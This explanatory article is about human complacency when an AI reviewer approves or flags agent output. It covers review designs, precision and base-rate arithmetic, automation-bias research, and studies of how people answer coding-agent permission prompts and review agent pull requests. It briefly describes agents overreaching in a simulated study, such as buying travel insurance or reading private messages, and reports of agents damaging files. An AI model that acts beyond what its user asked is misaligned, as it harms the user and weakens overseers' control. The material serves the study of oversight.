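# Human complacency and triage when an AI reviewer approves or flags agent output

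## How agent work passes through an AI reviewer to a person

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands, and writing code or prose. Agent output is the result the agent hands over, or an action it proposes but has not yet taken. In many organisations, a second AI now examines this output before a person does. This AI reviewer may be a different model, or the same model in a separate call with different instructions. Its verdict is an approval, a flag (a warning that the item may be defective and needs attention), or a confidence score. A person then accepts the work, reads it more closely, sends it back, or leaves it unread.

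Software development offers the clearest examples because programmers routinely checked one another's work long before agents arrived. An author submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. One or more colleagues read it and comment, the author revises, and someone merges the change once the colleagues approve. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams in the 2000s and 2010s added automated checks, requiring that a change compile and pass its tests before any colleague looked at it. A test checks something narrow, such as whether a function still returns the expected number. An AI reviewer judges much more, up to whether the whole change is fit to merge, and nobody can tell from a single verdict how often the reviewer is wrong.

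The matter is pressing because agents produce so much work. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That share counts pull requests, not lines of code. It includes only agents that GitHub can detect, so Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, describes it as a minimum.

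### Advisory, filter and replacement designs

Developers disagree about how much of the reviewing people should still do. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe a sharp split in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, their analysis of a sample of 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads. Some practitioners complain that human review has become the bottleneck, and some conclude that AI reviewers, or the agent's own checks on its work, can replace it entirely. Others fear that developers will stop understanding their own code if they stop reading it. The disagreement involves three ways of arranging the review chain, which differ in what reaches the person.

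In an advisory design, the person sees every item with the verdict beside it. Copilot code review, GitHub's own AI reviewer, works this way by default. It usually finishes within 30 seconds and leaves a comment, which GitHub says does not count toward the approvals required to merge a pull request. Advisory review has become ordinary. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. An advisory design removes nothing from the person's queue, so it can save effort only if the verdict leads the person to read faster or read less.

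In a filter design, the person sees only the items that the AI reviewer flags or scores as uncertain, and the rest go through. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes one such system, RADAR, which puts changes from AI tools and bots through safety checks, a numerical risk score, and a review by a language model. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer. Meta also runs RADAR on changes that its engineers write themselves, but by default only the 5% with the lowest risk scores qualify. Those that pass every check need no human review, even later. Permission systems in some coding agents apply a similar filter to the commands that an agent tries to run. A filter saves people from reviewing the items that go through, but it also means no human reviewer will catch a defect in them.

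In a replacement design, the AI reviewer's decision takes effect by itself, and a person steps in only as a fallback, for instance when the AI reviewer can't decide or something breaks later. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that moves toward this design. When an organisation turns it on, Copilot can submit an approval that counts toward the required number. Like a colleague's approval, it lapses if the author pushes new code. In a repository that requires one approval, a change can then satisfy the review rule even if no person except its author has looked at it, and the author may have looked only briefly at what the agent wrote.

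Some firms go further. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM gives its agents the instruction "Code must not be reviewed by humans". They also report that AI review has largely replaced human review at one mid-sized company, where management's demand for twice the output doubled the review load. In contrast, guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, require human review of every pull request. This rule excludes both the filter and the replacement design but allows an advisory AI reviewer. It does not by itself specify how closely the person has to read.

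The designs are less distinct in practice than in name. One setting turns Copilot from an adviser into an approver. A person who faces a long advisory queue and opens only the flagged changes is using the AI reviewer as a filter, whatever the organisation calls it. Identifying the design a team really has requires knowing what people open and read, as well as what the workflow shows them.

### An illustrative example: 1,000 changes

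Suppose agents submit 1,000 code changes, of which 50 are defective. The AI reviewer flags 40 of the defective changes and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative figures | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Approved | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of items that are defective before any review, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of defective items that the AI reviewer flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 of the 135 that somebody has to deal with, or about 30%. People easily confuse recall and precision because both fractions have the same numerator, the 40 defective changes that the reviewer flagged.

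An AI reviewer that finds four defects in five may sound as though its flags should mostly be right. In the example, seven flags in ten are wrong. The reason is the base rate. Sound changes outnumber defective ones by nineteen to one, so even a modest tendency to flag sound work (10% of it, in the example) produces more wrong flags than there are defects to find. The general relation is

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate)),

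where the false-flag rate is the share of sound items that the AI reviewer flags. With the example's numbers this gives 0.040 ÷ 0.135, or about 0.30. If the agents improved until only 1% of their changes were defective, and the AI reviewer stayed exactly as it was, it would flag 8 defective changes and 99 sound ones, and precision would fall to about 7%. A figure for precision therefore belongs to an AI reviewer together with a particular stream of work. It may not hold for another team, or for the same team a year later.

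Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The AI reviewer in the example judges 895 of 1,000 changes correctly, so it is 89.5% accurate. A program that approved every change would be 95% accurate but would let through all 50 defects.

Of the 865 approved changes, 10 are defective, which is 1.2%, or about one in 87, compared with one in 20 before review. An approval is therefore real evidence that a change is sound, and it is sensible for a person to give approved changes somewhat less scrutiny than unreviewed ones. How much less depends on the harm a missed defect would do. In the table, a misspelled label and a security flaw in the login page each count as one defect. A 1.2% defect rate may be fine if most of the 10 missed defects are as minor as the label, but it may be intolerable if they are as serious as the login flaw.

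An escaped defect is one that passes every check and reaches use. Whether the 10 missed defects escape depends on the design. With an advisory AI reviewer, the person sees all 1,000 changes and could, in principle, catch all 50 defects. Under a filter, the person reads only the 135 flagged changes, over 86% fewer, and the 10 missed defects go through unless a later test catches them. Reading the flagged changes carefully cannot reduce that number, and dismissing a correct flag adds to it. Under replacement, the same 10 go through, and unless a person steps in, the 95 sound changes that were wrongly flagged are blocked or sent back to an agent for repairs they do not need.

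The table's bottom row is complete, which is unrealistic for a working team. People who follow up the flags check each one, so they soon learn that about 30% are right. Nobody routinely checks the approvals, so the number of defects among them, 10 in the table, stays unknown until a defect causes trouble, and so does the recall figure.

### Terms for how the person responds

Researchers in aviation, medicine and other fields studied people working with automated aids well before language models existed, and their terms apply to AI reviewers with little change.

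Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which the automated cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The definition covers omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not detect it. In the example, this could happen with the 10 defective approvals, if the person merges a bad change because no flag appeared. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation. This could happen with the 95 wrong flags, if the person rejects or rewrites sound code. Deferring to every flag is therefore also automation bias, and it wastes work, though discussions of AI review tend to focus on missed defects.

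Complacency means checking automated work less than its known error rate warrants. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions vary but agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and failures follow. A person who leaves approved changes unread is not necessarily complacent, because in a filter design that is the job. Calling someone complacent requires a stated standard, such as reading one approved change in twenty, and setting that standard requires at least a rough idea of how many approvals are wrong.

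Complacency and automation bias overlap when a person accepts a defective change without checking it because the AI reviewer approved it. Rejecting a sound change because of a flag, without examining it, is also automation bias, but it doesn't involve a failure to monitor approvals.

Two further terms, compliance and reliance, describe behaviour without judging it. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance is not acting when it raises none. For an AI reviewer, compliance concerns flags, and reliance concerns approvals or silence. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measured compliance as the percentage of the aid's alarms that the screener confirmed, and reliance as the percentage of its all-clears that the screener accepted.

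Of the 1,000 changes, the AI reviewer flagged 135 and approved 865. A person who checked everything and never made a mistake would confirm 40 of the flags and pass 855 of the approvals, for a compliance of 30% and a reliance of 98.8%. A person who followed every verdict without checking would score 100% on both. Their reliance would differ by only 1.2 percentage points, even though the second person would let through all 10 defects that the reviewer missed. High reliance is to be expected when most approvals are right, so one cannot tell from the percentage alone whether anyone is checking.

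Comparing each person's own work with and without the aid avoids part of this difficulty. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports an experiment in which participants worked for a time without the automated aid and then with it. The researchers measured reliance as how far a person's threshold for calling something a problem moved after a green cue, and compliance as how far it moved after a red one. Someone who ignored the aid entirely would show no shift, however often they happened to agree with it. The measure requires a period of unaided work, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory than in a team with a full review queue.

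*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that compliance and reliance refer only to observable behaviour and do not imply a particular psychological cause, such as trust. A developer may merge an approved change unread because she trusts the AI reviewer, because she is tired, or because she has worked out that one defect in 87 is a risk her team can accept. All three count as reliance, but only the last is based on a judgment about the error rate.

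## Why people check less after an approval

Leaving approved work unread can be complacency or a sound decision, depending on how much checking the work deserves. A short calculation can provide a standard for that.

### When reading an approved change pays

Reading a change is worth the time when

P(defective) × P(reader finds the defect) × cost of an escaped defect > cost of reading.

The left side is the expected benefit of reading, which is the chance that the change has a defect, times the chance that this reader would notice it, times the work that noticing it saves. Both sides are measured in minutes of working time. Suppose a careful read takes 20 minutes, the reader notices 70% of defects, and an escaped defect takes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, to trace and repair. These figures are illustrative. The chance of a defect comes from the earlier example of 1,000 changes,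 which is also illustrative.

| What the reader knows | Chance of a defect | Expected benefit of reading | A 20-minute read pays if an escaped defect costs more than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No verdict yet | 5% | 35 minutes | 571 minutes |
| AI reviewer approved | 1.2% | 8 minutes | 2,471 minutes |
| AI reviewer flagged | 30% | 207 minutes | 96 minutes |

Before the AI reviewer gives a verdict, reading a change takes 20 minutes and saves an expected 35, so it is worth doing. After an approval, the expected saving drops to about 8 minutes, which is less than the reading takes. Finding one defect among the approved changes takes 2,471 minutes of reading on average, or about 124 reads of 20 minutes each. Reading all 865 approved changes would take 288 hours and catch 7 of the 10 missed defects, saving about 117 hours of later trouble. On these figures, a team that stops reading approved changes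 has made a reasonable choice.

Complacency here means checking less than the calculation supports, and the amount it supports varies from change to change. If a defect in the login page would waste 10,000 minutes, reading an approved change to that page has an expected benefit of 81 minutes, four times as long as the reading takes. Someone who reads neither approved login changes nor approved label changes is complacent only about the login changes. People can also skim a change instead of reading it in full. A three-minute skim that catches 30% of defects has an expected benefit of about 3.5 minutes even after an approval, so it is just worth doing.

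The weak point is the 1.2% defect rate among approved changes, which a team seldom knows. Suppose the AI reviewer actually caught half of the defects instead of four in five. Then 25 of 880 approved changes would be defective, and reading one would save 19.9 minutes on average, almost exactly the time the read takes. The team would see 880 approvals instead of 865, and couldn't tell from that number that its policy had gone from clearly right to no better than the alternative.

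The 70% is uncertain too. Defects that remain after an approval are ones the AI reviewer missed, and some will also be hard for a person to find. If the reader finds only 35% of them, the expected benefit falls to 4 minutes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the reader's skill also declines with long use of automation, because people get less practice at the reasoning that oversight requires. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. If it is right, each unread change slightly reduces the reader's ability to find later defects, and the rule leaves this out.

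### A higher threshold for calling something defective

An approval can also affect how people judge the changes they do read. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical model of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates a person's sensitivity from their threshold. Sensitivity is how well they can tell defective items from sound ones. The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before they call an item defective. If an approval leads a reader to raise their threshold, they will reject fewer sound changes and miss more defects, even if their sensitivity stays the same.

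The theory also specifies where the threshold should be. The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear in a defective change than in a sound one. The strength a reader should require before rejecting a change is proportional to the odds that the change is sound. In the example, those odds are 19 to 1 before any verdict and 85.5 to 1 after an approval, so a reader should require evidence 4.5 times as strong to reject an approved change. After a flag, the odds are only about 2.4 to 1, so evidence one-eighth as strong as before any verdict should be enough.

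This adjustment alone can cut detection sharply. Suppose the reader's suspicion of sound changes follows a bell curve, and their suspicion of defective changes follows the same curve shifted two standard deviations higher. A threshold that catches 70% of the defects will then also reject 7% of the sound changes. If the reader raises the threshold by the recommended factor of 4.5, detection falls to 41% and wrongful rejections fall to about 1%. The reader in this example still studies every line as closely as before, so a drop in detection after approvals does not prove carelessness. The drop does make reading less worthwhile, because the expected benefit of reading an approved change falls from 8 minutes at 70% detection to less than 5 at 41%.

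The factor of 4.5 assumes that the reader's evidence is independent of the AI reviewer's. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed the more realistic case in which a person and an automated alarm watch the same process and their errors partly coincide. Designers usually set such an alarm to give the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed mathematically that this setting does not give the best performance for the person and the alarm together, because the result depends heavily on how the person monitors. By the same reasoning, the AI reviewer that scores best when tested alone may not leave the fewest escaped defects once people respond to its verdicts. Their paper models flight decks and control rooms, so it doesn't show how far real people move their thresholds.

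### Rare defects and wandering minds

An approval makes defects rarer among the approved items, and visual search experiments show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose four-fold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later found the same pattern in specialists. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that expert mammographers missed 30% of cancers mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common.

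The effect continues when items are very rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. This is relevant when an AI reviewer has removed the common kinds of defect, because each remaining kind may be one that readers almost never see.

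Most of the effect seems to be a shift in the threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most with targets on 2% to 5% of trials. When targets were rare, people were more inclined to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The standardised shift in threshold was 1.80, which is very large for psychology. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

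Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A code reviewer gets similar feedback, though slower and less reliable, each time an approved change goes live and nothing breaks. It is uncertain whether slow feedback has the same effect. The meta-analysis found no effect from summaries given after a block of trials, but all of those estimates came from a single publication.

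Some of this shift is optimal under signal detection theory, and the account of the mammography study describes the response as "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, though it may serve people badly in medical screening. A threshold that keeps total errors low will be too high if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with missed cancers and perhaps missed security flaws.

A newer experiment suggests another explanation, that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials. The T appeared on 10% of trials for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the trials, the program asked people whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. On trials with a T, people's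 minds wandered more if Ts were rare, and they missed more Ts when their minds wandered. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, adding how rare the T was improved their predictions only a little.

Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering explains everything, partly because the competing models fitted almost equally well. Their result is also hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis. In their data, mind wandering led to more false alarms as well as more misses, which looks like a loss of sensitivity, but the pooled studies show no reliable loss of sensitivity. The difference matters for anyone reading approved work, because raising the threshold for reporting a problem can be the right response to an approval, while mind wandering has no compensating benefit. All of these tasks are also much simpler than reviewing code. Spotting a T takes seconds and no reasoning,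 so the effects may not be the same size in code review.

### Attention that moves to other work

Most people who supervise automation also have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this situation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, using a simulated flight task. Volunteers kept a moving target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The volunteers had to step in whenever the system missed a malfunction. Its reliability stayed constant at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some volunteers, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

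Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability noticed about a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability noticed 82%. The average error rate was much the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the gap. Volunteers seem to have monitored less closely because reliability was constant, although changing reliability is arguably a good reason to check more often. When they had only the gauges to watch, they monitored well even with constant reliability.

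In the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from this and later studies that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They report that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They conclude much the same about automation bias, and add that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A senior engineer with her own code to write and a queue of approved pull requests is in much the same position as the volunteers at the flight task, and reminding her to review carefully doesn't reduce her competing work.

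Because attention is limited, a person with several tasks should check the most reliable one least often. Checking approved work less is complacent only when the person cuts back further than the error rate and the stakes justify. A steady run of good approvals makes this hard for them to judge, because someone who has seen no failures has little evidence for estimating the error rate.

### Effort behind another checker

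After an approval, the reader also knows that a reviewer has already checked the work. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether it occurs when the partner is a machine. They asked 42 students to find manufacturing defects in 320 images of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found.

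The robot was a prop, and the researchers scripted its marks. It marked every defect in the first 240 images, then missed 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80 images. Participants saw each image blurred except inside a small window they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. The researchers expected participants who checked boards after the robot to search less of each board or to search faster.

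People working alone and people checking after the robot both uncovered roughly 90% of each board, took about the same time, and said they had tried hard. But those working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five critical defects, while those checking after the robot found 3.30. A team that logged only the time spent on each board would have missed this difference. Cymek and colleagues infer that the second group kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. They cite an earlier experiment in which people using an automated assistant called up the information that revealed its error, failed to notice the error, and afterwards could not say what the information had been.

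The result is only suggestive. It is based on five defects and is significant at the 5% level (Z = −1.83) only if one tests solely for a difference in the predicted direction. The design also leaves the cause unclear. People working alone saw defects on about a quarter of the images and had to find them all themselves, while people checking after the robot went through 240 images without an unmarked defect. The second group may have missed more because unmarked defects had become rare, regardless of how they felt about sharing the work.

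Research on pairs of human inspectors offers some independent support for social loafing. In a study that Cymek and colleagues describe, two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. When the first was nearly error-free, the second checked less often as time went on and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. The first checker's reliability appears to matter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier experiments found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner can lead people to work harder. If AI reviewers have the same effect, people will check less carefully after them as the reviewers improve. The total number of missed defects could still fall, because better reviewers would leave fewer for people to find.

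### Complacency or sensible sampling

Critics have long suspected that "complacency" is often a label for sensible behaviour. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that researchers inferred complacency from missed failures, when even a person who checks an automated system at the best possible rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. In the earlier example, a developer who fully reads one approved change in twenty, chosen at random, will catch about 3.5% of the defects that the AI reviewer missed. That record would look negligent after an incident, but it is more reading than the calculation supports when each escaped defect takes up 1,000 minutes.

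The objection is right about what a missed defect can prove, but it does not excuse every miss. It explains why a person might leave an item unopened, since sensible sampling saves time. It explains less well why the circuit-board inspectors found fewer defects than people working alone, because they spent just as much time.

To separate the two, researchers need to measure the checking itself, for example by recording which approved changes people open and how long they read, and then change one of the quantities in the rule. They could tell people that the AI reviewer's recall has dropped, or give them changes where a defect would do far more harm. Someone who samples sensibly will read more in both cases, and less if reading becomes slower. Someone whose reading stays the same is not weighing the risk, even if the amount they read happens to be about right. The test is fair only if people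 know about the change. At a defect rate of 1.2%, a reader who catches 70% of defects finds one in about 124 approved changes, so people who weren't told could work for months before noticing that the AI reviewer had got worse.

To measure how well people read, researchers need to use changes with known defects and count wrongful rejections as well as misses. If an approval has only raised the reader's threshold for rejecting a change, misses will go up and wrongful rejections will go down. If the reader has stopped concentrating, misses will go up but wrongful rejections will not go down. Cymek and colleagues did not measure wrongful marks, so their data cannot show which happened.

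Recent evidence from AI systems partly fits both accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, as the rule for reading would predict. People with a favourable attitude towards AI were also less likely to correct wrong suggestions. That is harder to defend as sensible sampling, because liking AI does not make a particular suggestion more accurate, but it could still be reasonable if the attitude came from good experience with similar tools.

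Those participants were correcting suggestions, whereas a reader of approved agent output has to find problems that nothing on the screen points to. Direct repeats of the older experiments with a language model as the first checker are still hard to find, and the closest observations come from software work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. A passed test works much like an approval here. The assumption is reasonable if such code is rarely defective and the defects are easy to fix, but it is complacent if the developers would make it just as readily for code where a defect could do serious harm, such as the login page.

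## How scrutiny of agent work fades with repetition

Researchers have begun to measure how people check real or realistic agent output, using planted commands and bugs, and public code review records. In most of these studies, people saw no verdict from an AI reviewer, so the results mainly describe how well people check agents on their own, without an approval giving them a further reason to relax.

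### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command, change a file or connect to an outside service. A session can contain dozens of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how people answer them in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything harmful. The testers saw no AI verdict. Anthropic separately gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI reviewer that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes.

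The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat throughout.

The decline fits the experiments on rare targets, since after 50 harmless prompts in a row people expect another. But the decline accounts for only part of the failure, because even early in a session about five testers in six let the command through. Each tester also met only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start.

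The 13.6% figure has other limitations. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command would not have harmed them, and developers guarding their own code might do better. The comparison also leaves out safe commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how often safe commands were wrongly blocked in this experiment. The company published the results to support making the classifier the default in its own product. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because the setting was the same at the first prompt as at the fiftieth, although boredom may set in sooner when nothing is at stake.

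### What a human second look would have added

Anthropic also compared the classifier's and testers' decisions command by command. Testers approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked and blocked 6 that it allowed.

| Planted commands | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

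If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers' 1,053 decisions would have stopped six more commands, and 110 would still have gone through.

If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They blocked only 5% of those, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked. The classifier and the testers therefore tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked more innocent than others. If the results for each planted command were independent, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and a few deceptive ones shown to many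 testers could produce the same pattern.

The earlier calculation assumed that a reader would find 70% of the defects left after an approval. Answering a prompt takes seconds and reading a change takes minutes, so the 5% does not apply directly to reading changes. But it shows that a second check can add little when both checkers tend to miss the same things.

The result also depends on whether the classifier or a person makes the final decision. If the classifier could only refer suspicious commands to a person, and that person answered as these testers did, the two together would have stopped 137 commands, fewer than the testers stopped alone. People would presumably look harder at a command they knew an AI had flagged, but the experiment cannot show how much harder, because the testers had no such warning.

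In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through 18 scripted, simulated actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group of 34 people decided on all 18 actions. For another group of 44, a language model had already allowed eight actions and left the other ten for people to decide, including all seven that overreached.

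Of the actions shown to the second group, 70% were overreaching, compared with 39% for the first group, so the second group had reason to be more suspicious. It approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, and the first group approved 40.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that fewer, better-chosen prompts made people more careful. The prompts described each action neutrally, without a warning, and nobody told participants how often the model's referrals were justified. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in both groups allowed.

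### Prompts approved, plans rejected

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, but when it presents a plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Most permission prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review them. It is worrying only when considered alongside the results for the planted commands.

Plans and permission prompts differ in how easy they are to judge, as well as in how much attention people give them. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and a user may reject it because they want something else. A permission prompt often shows a command whose effects are hard to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and people's files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those,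 the user had let the agent proceed without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and some reports fall into both groups. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Someone could read that prompt carefully and still not know whether to refuse. Some users may therefore approve quickly because they have sensibly judged that reading the prompt would not help.

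Developers also seem to move their checking to the planning stage deliberately. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Many put a lot of effort into drafting plans with their agents but rarely watched the agents work. Afterwards, several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. This saves time as long as agents keep to their plans. A permission prompt is one of the few places where a developer could see an agent depart from the plan before the change takes effect.

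Developers' accounts suggest they know their attention slips. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

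*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which is not a reliable difference. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither measured the effect of an AI verdict.

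Many users eventually remove the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in earlier usage data, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that grew with experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks, although The Decoder describes that increase as modest. Some of the apparent decline in scrutiny is therefore a shift from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. Users can intervene when an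 agent drifts off course over half an hour, but they cannot react in time to a command that deletes a folder in a second.

### Reviewers who approve more as they go

Code review provides a longer record than one session of prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in popular public projects on GitHub. Their 11,429 reviews cover about seven months of 2025, so the agents were older than current ones. The researchers ordered the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into tenths.

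| Reviews of agent-written pull requests | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the remaining reviews, the reviewer commented without approving or asking for changes. The approval rate rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

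Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely, whereas these reviewers left 22% fewer comments. But under the earlier rule for when reading is worthwhile, a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent should inspect its work less closely. The number of comments is also a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect, since they often comment on problems and will write less about better code even if they read it just as carefully.

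Better agent code could therefore produce the whole pattern in the table. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. If reviewers stayed equally careful, the halving of change requests would mean that about half as many changes needed rework by the end. That would be a large improvement in seven months, though not an implausible one for AI agents.

In the same projects, the approval rate for agent-written pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human-written ones fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient towards everyone. But the rise for agent-written pull requests could reflect either better agents or reviewers' habituation to agent work, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

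Approval followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date. This suggests that improvements in the agent don't fully explain the rise in approvals, because an update reaches all users at once and its effect should follow the date. The evidence is weak, however, because experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, and the typical reviewer contributed only 17 reviews. Reviewers may also learn which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them, so the code they receive would improve as they gain experience. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so the study shows that approvals rose and comments fell, but not that more defects got through.

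### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Some of those 400 people had probably seen an AI's comments before writing their own, because AI reviewers are common in the study's collection of pull requests. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted who had reviewed 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the same collection. They found no recorded review for 61%. Of the rest, AI alone had reviewed 59%, people alone 10%, and both 31%. People had therefore left a recorded review on only 16% of all the pull requests.

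In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing them at nearly the same rate, 30.1% and 30.8% respectively. But about 26% of their comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Excluding those instructions and commands to other automated tools, people left about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. These counts still include brief remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

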